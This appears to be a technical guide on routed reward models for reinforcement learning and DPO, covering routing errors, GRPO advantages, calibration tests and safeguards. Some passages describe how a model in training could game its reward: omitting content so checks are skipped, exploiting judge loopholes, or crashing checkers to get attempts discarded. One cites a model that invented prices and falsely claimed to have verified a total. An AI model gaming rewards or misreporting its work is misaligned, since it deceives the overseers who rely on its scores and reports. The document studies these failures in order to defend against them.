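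The next step is oracle routing, which routes each prompt by its labelled needs instead of the router's choices. Only the pairs on which the two systems disagree affect the difference in accuracy. Suppose they disagree on 40 pairs, and oracle routing is right on 28 of them and the router on 12. The router's mistakes then lose a net 16 pairs, or 3.2 points, with a standard error of roughly the square root of 40, about 6.3 pairs or 1.3 points. Running the routed system twice with the same settings shows how many verdicts change without any change in routing, a control that the IFBench comparison lacked.

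Oracle routing shows the total cost of the errors but not what each module contributes. For that, the builder forces one module on for every prompt, then off for every prompt, and leaves the others as the router chose them. The results might look like this:

| | Fact check forced off | Fact check forced on |
|---|---|---|
| Fact check needed | 62% | 74% |
| Fact check not needed | 80% | 75% |

Here $G$ is 12 points and $L$ is 5. Never running the fact check gives 74.6% overall, and always running it gives 74.7%, so the module adds almost nothing without a router. With the hit and false-activation rates above, the formula predicts 77.3% for the router and 78.2% for perfect routing. Needless checks account for 0.7 points of that 0.9-point gap, and missed ones for 0.2. The builder should therefore narrow the description of the fact check before trying to catch the nine prompts the router still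 misses.

If forcing the module on doesn't help even where people judged it necessary, the problem is in the module or the weights, and a better router won't fix it. The prediction also depends on the misrouted prompts being typical of their group. If the routed system scores well below 77.3% in an actual run, the router may be missing the prompts where the fact check matters most, and those nine prompts are worth examining after all.

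## Using the reward to select responses and train models

Pairwise tests measure how often a routed reward scores the better of two responses higher. In practice, developers use the reward to select the best of many candidates or to guide thousands of training updates, where its errors can do more harm.

### Choosing the best of 32 responses

Peng and colleagues tested RewardAgent as a response selector on three benchmarks. TriviaQA asks factual questions with short answers, and IFEval and CELLO test instruction following. A language model wrote 32 responses to each prompt, and the researchers used a reward to pick one. They ran the experiment once with Llama 3 8B writing the responses and once with GPT-4o.

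Peng and colleagues compared ArmoRM alone with the GPT-4o mini version of RewardAgent, using either its own router or oracle routing. The oracle ran only the fact check on TriviaQA and only the constraint check on the other two benchmarks. For both models that generated responses, RewardAgent chose better responses than ArmoRM, and oracle routing improved the results further. The paper shows these results in graphs, without a table of values.

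RewardAgent ran its checks on GPT-4o mini, so the GPT-4o result shows that a weaker model's checks can improve a stronger model's answers. The Llama 3 8B result is less informative because some of the TriviaQA gain may come from GPT-4o mini's better knowledge, since GPT-4o mini also supplied the evidence. Asking GPT-4o mini the question directly might have worked just as well.

The TriviaQA test also omits an obvious baseline, which is to choose the most common answer. The models gave direct answers to 500 questions, and an answer counted as correct if it exactly matched the reference. Thirty-two short answers to "Who first climbed Qomolangma?" will include only a few different names, so a program could find the most common one with very little computation. ArmoRM is a weak baseline here because it has little to judge in an answer of two or three words.

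On IFEval and CELLO, selection quality depends on how many candidates are good. Suppose a checker accepts every response that obeys a constraint and wrongly accepts 5% of those that break it. If 30% of responses obey the constraint, about ten of the 32 candidates pass correctly and one passes wrongly. If only 2% obey it, the expected numbers are 0.6 and 1.6, so most of the responses that pass are bad. Sampling more candidates adds false passes at the same rate. A builder should therefore test the checkers on prompts that the language model usually gets wrong.

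### Building preference pairs for DPO

Peng and colleagues also used RewardAgent to label training data for DPO. They started from a version of Zephyr-7B trained only on example answers, and they used two sets of responses. The first came from UltraFeedback, an existing dataset with four responses to each prompt from various language models. For the second, Zephyr generated eight responses to each of 20,000 UltraFeedback prompts. In both sets, they paired each prompt's highest-scoring response with its lowest-scoring one.

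The table gives results as percentages, except for MT-Bench, where a language model grades chat answers out of ten. RewardAgent refers to the Llama version.

| Responses and labels | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA | IFEval | CELLO | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 58.9 | 28.8 | 54.8 | 39.5 | 43.3 | 51.5 | 5.2 |
| UltraFeedback, GPT-4 labels | 58.7 | 29.3 | 54.0 | 42.0 | 56.8 | 62.0 | 6.0 |
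| UltraFeedback, ArmoRM | 58.1 | 29.9 | 52.5 | 45.0 | 58.6 | 60.8 | 6.0 |
| UltraFeedback, RewardAgent | 59.1 | 30.5 | 55.1 | 44.1 | 59.4 | 60.1 | 5.8 |
| Zephyr's own, ArmoRM | 58.4 | 30.4 | 51.6 | 44.4 | 52.7 | 58.1 | 6.0 |
| Zephyr's own, RewardAgent | 59.5 | 31.3 | 55.3 | 48.5 | 58.2 | 65.7 | 6.1 |

When trained on Zephyr's own responses, the model using RewardAgent's labels beat the one using ArmoRM's on all seven benchmarks, with the largest gains on CELLO (7.6 points) and IFEval (5.5 points). The advantage on TriviaQA came mostly from avoiding a loss, as ArmoRM's labels lowered the score from 54.8% to 51.6%, while RewardAgent's left it almost unchanged at 55.3%.

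With UltraFeedback data, RewardAgent's labels led to higher scores than ArmoRM's on four benchmarks and lower scores on TruthfulQA, CELLO and MT-Bench. GPT-4's labels also led to higher scores than RewardAgent's on CELLO and MT-Bench, although Peng and colleagues write that RewardAgent's labels consistently beat GPT-4's. They report no repeated training runs, so differences of a point or less could be due to chance.

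One plausible reason for the contrast is that UltraFeedback's responses come from models of different quality, so an ordinary reward model can often pick out the best one. Zephyr's eight responses to a prompt are probably more alike, and their remaining differences are more often ones a check can detect.

The Llama version did well here even though its router did poorly on the reward benchmarks. Taking the highest and lowest of eight scores may have helped, because a wide gap in scores is less likely to come from one routing error. The researchers didn't repeat the DPO experiment with oracle routing, so it's unclear how much the router's mistakes harmed training.

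### From DPO to reinforcement learning

Peng and colleagues did not run reinforcement learning, because it takes a lot of computation. Their DPO result doesn't show how well the reward would work in reinforcement learning, because DPO uses fixed labels, so Zephyr could not learn to exploit the reward's weaknesses.

Many current systems use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The language model writes a group of responses to one prompt, and each response gets an advantage, which compares its reward $r_i$ with the rest of the group:

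$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. For example, a group might contain only two Qomolangma biographies, both within the word limit: B, which has the right height, and the shortened A, which has the wrong one. With both checks, B's reward is 2.02 and A's is 1.54, so their advantages are +1 and −1. If the router misses the fact check, the rewards become 1.12 and 1.14, and the advantages reverse to −1 and +1.

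The formula divides by the spread of the rewards, so the second update is as large as the first even though A's reward is only 0.02 higher. If the router skips a needed check, a tiny difference in the base reward model's scores can therefore produce a full-size update in the wrong direction.

Meta used separate checks in reinforcement learning before RewardAgent. *The Perfect Blend* (Xu, Helenowski and colleagues, 2024) introduced a Mixture of Judges, which gives each type of task its own judges to detect reward hacking. Its training method treats the judges' requirements as constraints instead of adding conflicting rewards together. This reduces the risk that a high preference score makes up for a violation. Because the judges are chosen by task, a response can't change which judges evaluate it.

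### How Argos scores a response

*Multimodal Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Verifier for AI Agents* (Tan, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes Argos, a routed reward that Microsoft researchers built for questions about images and videos. The model being trained writes out its reasoning and gives coordinates for the objects it mentions. For example, if asked what time a station clock shows, it might give the coordinates of the clock and each of its hands before it answers "10:15".

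Argos scores such a response in four steps:

1. Parsing: a program separates the reasoning from the final answer and extracts each pair of coordinates with the name of the object. For videos, GPT-4o also extracts timestamps and descriptions of events.
2. Selection: a language model reads the question, the image or video, the reference answer and the parsed response, then chooses from six scoring functions.
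3. Scoring: the chosen functions test the answer, the coordinates and sometimes the reasoning.
4. Aggregation: a gated formula combines the results.

The selection prompt requires the router to choose one function that tests coordinates, either the one for natural images or the one for charts, documents and other synthetic images. The router must also choose exactly one test of the answer. Exact matching suits multiple-choice questions and counts, a 5% tolerance suits measurements, and a language model's judgement suits free text. A test of the reasoning is optional.

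To test coordinates in a photo, one model finds the named object and another traces its outline. Each point scores 1 if it falls inside the outline and 0 otherwise, and the grounding score is the average over all points. For a video, a language model also judges whether each described event happens in the stated segment. The reasoning score is the probability that a larger model assigns to the answer given the question, the image and the reasoning.

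The final reward is:

$$R = \begin{cases} R_{\mathrm{acc}} & \text{if } R_{\mathrm{acc}} < \tau \\[4pt] \dfrac{w_A R_{\mathrm{acc}} + w_G R_{\mathrm{ground}} + w_R R_{\mathrm{reason}}}{w_A + w_G + w_R} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Tan and colleagues set $w_A$, $w_G$ and the threshold $\tau$ to 1, and $w_R$ to 0.1. If the model gives the right time, three of its four points hit, and its reasoning scores 0.8, the reward is (1 + 0.75 + 0.08) / 2.1 = 0.87. If all four points miss instead, the reward is 0.51. If the time is wrong, the reward is 0, however accurate the points are.

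The gate prevents noise in the grounding score from ranking a wrong answer above a right one. The grounding score matters most on easy questions. If every response in a group is right, only the grounding and reasoning scores separate them, and GRPO scales up even small differences.

### What happened without Argos

To test the reward, Tan and colleagues trained two copies of the same model on a small set of counting questions. The model had already learned from written examples to point at objects by giving their coordinates. One copy was trained with the Argos reward and the other with a reward based only on whether its final answer was right. The second reward did not score pointing, and that copy's coordinates rapidly became less accurate. Its performance also fell on 1,500 questions from outside the training set.

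Another experiment used about 1,500 training examples and tested the models on eight benchmarks. Models trained with the full reward scored higher than models rewarded only for correct answers on seven of the benchmarks, and one point higher on average across all eight. The largest gain was 2.0 points, on CV-Bench, a test of spatial understanding. On CounterCurate, which tests relations such as left and right, the models rewarded only for correct answers did slightly better, with 82.5% against 81.9%.

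The final Argos model scored 85.3% on CounterCurate, against 61.4% for the Qwen2.5-VL 7B model it started from. But a model rewarded only for correct answers had already reached 82.5% in the smaller experiment, so most of the gain probably came from the earlier training on written examples. Argos also helped to select those examples. It scored a stronger model's eight attempts at each question and discarded questions whose best attempt scored below 0.7. Only about 3.1% of the attempts were usable.

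Both experiments compare a reward with extra terms to one without them, so neither tests the router itself. A fixed rule could probably make most of the same choices as the router, since the type of answer largely determines how to check it, but the experiments don't include such a rule.

### How routing errors act during training

When the router leaves out a check, training doesn't penalise the errors that the check would have found. The loss of accurate pointing without Argos is one example. Feng and colleagues saw another when they trained Qwen3-8B on several subjects at once. Prompts from GSM8K asked for four hash marks before the final answer, while prompts from another mathematics dataset asked for the answer in a LaTeX box. With each of three ordinary reward models, Qwen3-8B learned to use the box everywhere. Its GSM8K score fell from 32.0% to 0%, while its score on the other dataset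 rose.

A reward that used exact matching for mathematics raised the GSM8K score to 95.3%, and RLAR's routed reward raised it to 93.7%. A small formatting error that a program could have caught reduced a useful score to zero. In both examples, the reward lacked the check altogether. A router that skips the check only sometimes would cause similar but milder damage, though this is an inference.

If a router calls a module that a request doesn't need, training still rewards the model for whatever that module measures. In a hypothetical example, a router sends requests for poems to a fact checker. A line such as "the mountain swallowed the moon" may then lower the reward, and the model may learn to write more literal poems. In a related result, Pyatkin and colleagues trained a model only on code checks, and its general chat answers became worse.

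Feng and colleagues come closest to directly testing the effect of wrong routing in reinforcement learning. They replaced RLAR's selector with a random choice among the available reward tools, and results became worse on almost all the benchmarks. Random selection makes all kinds of routing errors, far more often than a working router would. The experiment therefore shows that the choice of tool matters, but it does not show how much harm a router would do if it were wrong, say, 5% of the time.

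### When the model can influence the router

Another risk is that the model in training can influence a router that reads its responses. In Argos, for example, Tan and colleagues run the grounding functions only when a response refers to points or video segments, and their formula has no rule for a missing grounding score. Suppose a response gives the right time, includes no coordinates and gets 0.8 for its reasoning. If the system drops the missing term and its weight, the reward is 1.08 / 1.1 = 0.98. A response with three good points out of four gets 0.87, so the model would learn to stop pointing. If the missing term counts as 0, the reward is 0.51, and the model gains nothing by leaving out the coordinates.

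That a model would learn such evasion is also an inference. Neither Tan and colleagues nor Feng and colleagues report that a model learned to avoid a check, although both use routers that read the response. But their reinforcement learning lasted only about 80 steps, and both systems had reference answers, which leave less room for evasion than open-ended requests do.

Whether a model learns such a trick during training depends partly on how often it produces the trick by chance. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) studies answers that language-model judges wrongly accept. An answer that the model produces 4% of the time and the judge accepts 10% of the time earns about one undeserved reward per training step. The researchers left out one judge because the loopholes they studied would have earned fewer than 0.17 rewards per step from it.

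A builder can make the same estimate for a router before training starts. Suppose 2% of responses are unusually vague and the router skips the fact check on half of them. A training step with 256 responses then contains about 2.6 skipped checks on average. If skipping the check raises the reward, the model will have examples of rewarded vagueness to learn from almost immediately.

### AgentOmnia's calibration tests

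GRPO compares each response with the group average, so one wrong score can also affect the correctly scored responses. The second column of the table shows the rewards that four responses should get. A router that reads responses then runs an unnecessary fact check on response 4 alone, which adds 0.7 to its reward.

| Response | Correct reward | Correct advantage | Reward after the error | Advantage after the error |
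|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | +1.34 | 0.6 | −0.11 |
| 2 | 0.5 | +0.45 | 0.5 | −0.55 |
| 3 | 0.4 | −0.45 | 0.4 | −0.99 |
| 4 | 0.3 | −1.34 | 1.0 | +1.65 |

Only one of the four rewards is wrong, but three of the advantages have changed sign, so training would now discourage the two best responses and encourage the worst one.

*AgentOmnia* describes five tests that a reward model should pass before reinforcement learning. They use groups of responses with trusted scores:

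- Rubric reliability measures accuracy on basic and advanced criteria separately, so that good results on formatting can't hide errors on complex procedures.
- Ranking agreement compares the order of the responses in each group with the correct order.
- Advantage direction measures how often the sign of the advantage is wrong.
- Advantage magnitude measures how far the advantages are from their correct values.
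- Scoring consistency measures how much the reward varies when it scores the same response again.

The test of direction combines two error rates. AdvFNR is the share of responses with a correctly positive advantage that get a negative one. AdvFPR is the share of responses with a correctly negative advantage that get a positive one. The score is a weighted harmonic mean:

$$C_{\mathrm{Dir}} = \left(\frac{\lambda}{1-\mathrm{AdvFPR}} + \frac{1-\lambda}{1-\mathrm{AdvFNR}}\right)^{-1}$$

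Here $\lambda$ sets the relative importance of the two errors, and a small constant prevents division by zero. In the example above, AdvFNR is 100% and AdvFPR is 50%, so the score is almost 0. An equally weighted average of the two success rates would give 0.25. The harmonic mean's stricter score is appropriate because a reward that penalizes every good response is useless, even if it treats half of the bad ones correctly.

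A weighted sum combines the five results, and the reward must also reach a minimum on each test. For a routed system, the builder should run the tests on the whole system, including the router. Testing each module separately would miss the error in the table, where the fact checker may have graded response 4 correctly and the only mistake was that the router ran it.

### Safeguards

The simplest safeguard is to choose the checks from the prompt alone, as RewardAgent does, so that a response cannot affect which checks are run on it. In the example above, a needless fact check that added 0.7 to all four rewards would not change any advantage. In practice, the check would add different amounts to different rewards, so it would still introduce noise. No published experiment seems to compare prompt-only routing with response-based routing in reinforcement learning, but the protection follows from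 the design.

Some checks, such as whether a response points to the right objects, only work if the response contains something to check. The builder can still decide from the prompt whether such a check applies, and give a response a score of 0 if it leaves out content the task required. For Argos, this would mean requiring coordinates whenever the question comes with an image.

If the router does read responses, the builder should record how often each module runs during training. The best way is to keep a fixed set of prompts and route the current model's responses at regular intervals. With 500 prompts and one response to each, a routing share of 40% has a standard error of about two percentage points, so a fall to 30% would be a clear warning. However, the share may have fallen because the responses became simpler for good reasons. Running every module on a small random sample would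 show whether the skipped checks would have found errors.

Routing shares won't reveal whether a model is exploiting a module that the router correctly selected. To detect this, the builder needs a measure of quality that is separate from the reward. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) measured a model's true accuracy on 200 held-out mathematics problems every five to ten steps, while a language-model judge supplied the reward. If the reward keeps rising while accuracy stalls or falls, the model is probably exploiting the judge.

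The outside reference check can also be wrong. The same researchers examined 300 answers from runs where the answer format had drifted, all of which the judge had accepted and the reference check had marked wrong. In 17 of them, the error came from the program that reads the answers.

People or a separate language model should also read responses that earn suspiciously high rewards. In a purchasing task described in *AgentOmnia*, the model invented prices for groceries that weren't listed and falsely claimed to have verified the total. The paper's audit uses a language model to distinguish real reward hacking from judge failures, environment faults and overly lenient criteria. These causes need different fixes, and better routing would fix few of them.

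When a check fails to run, the system needs a fallback, such as the language-model judge in *AgentOmnia*'s router. For faults that the model didn't cause, such as a failed connection or a scoring timeout, *AgentOmnia* instead discards the attempt to keep a false score out of the group average.

Discarding attempts is safe only if the model can't learn to cause the failures that get them discarded. Otherwise, it could learn to crash a strict checker whenever an attempt would score low. To limit this risk, *AgentOmnia* discards attempts that run out of space only if they pass basic checks, such as one for repeated tool calls, and gives the others a negative reward.

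The compute needed for scoring depends mostly on how much work the system repeats for each response. In the DPO experiment, RewardAgent had to score 160,000 of Zephyr's responses but needed only 20,000 routing decisions, one per prompt. Feng and colleagues report that 80 steps of reinforcement learning took about 120 million GPT-5 tokens and over 288 GPU hours when GPT-5 judged every response. With RLAR, which mostly uses GPT-5 to choose and build scoring tools that need less compute, the same training took 23.7 million tokens and 72 GPU hours.
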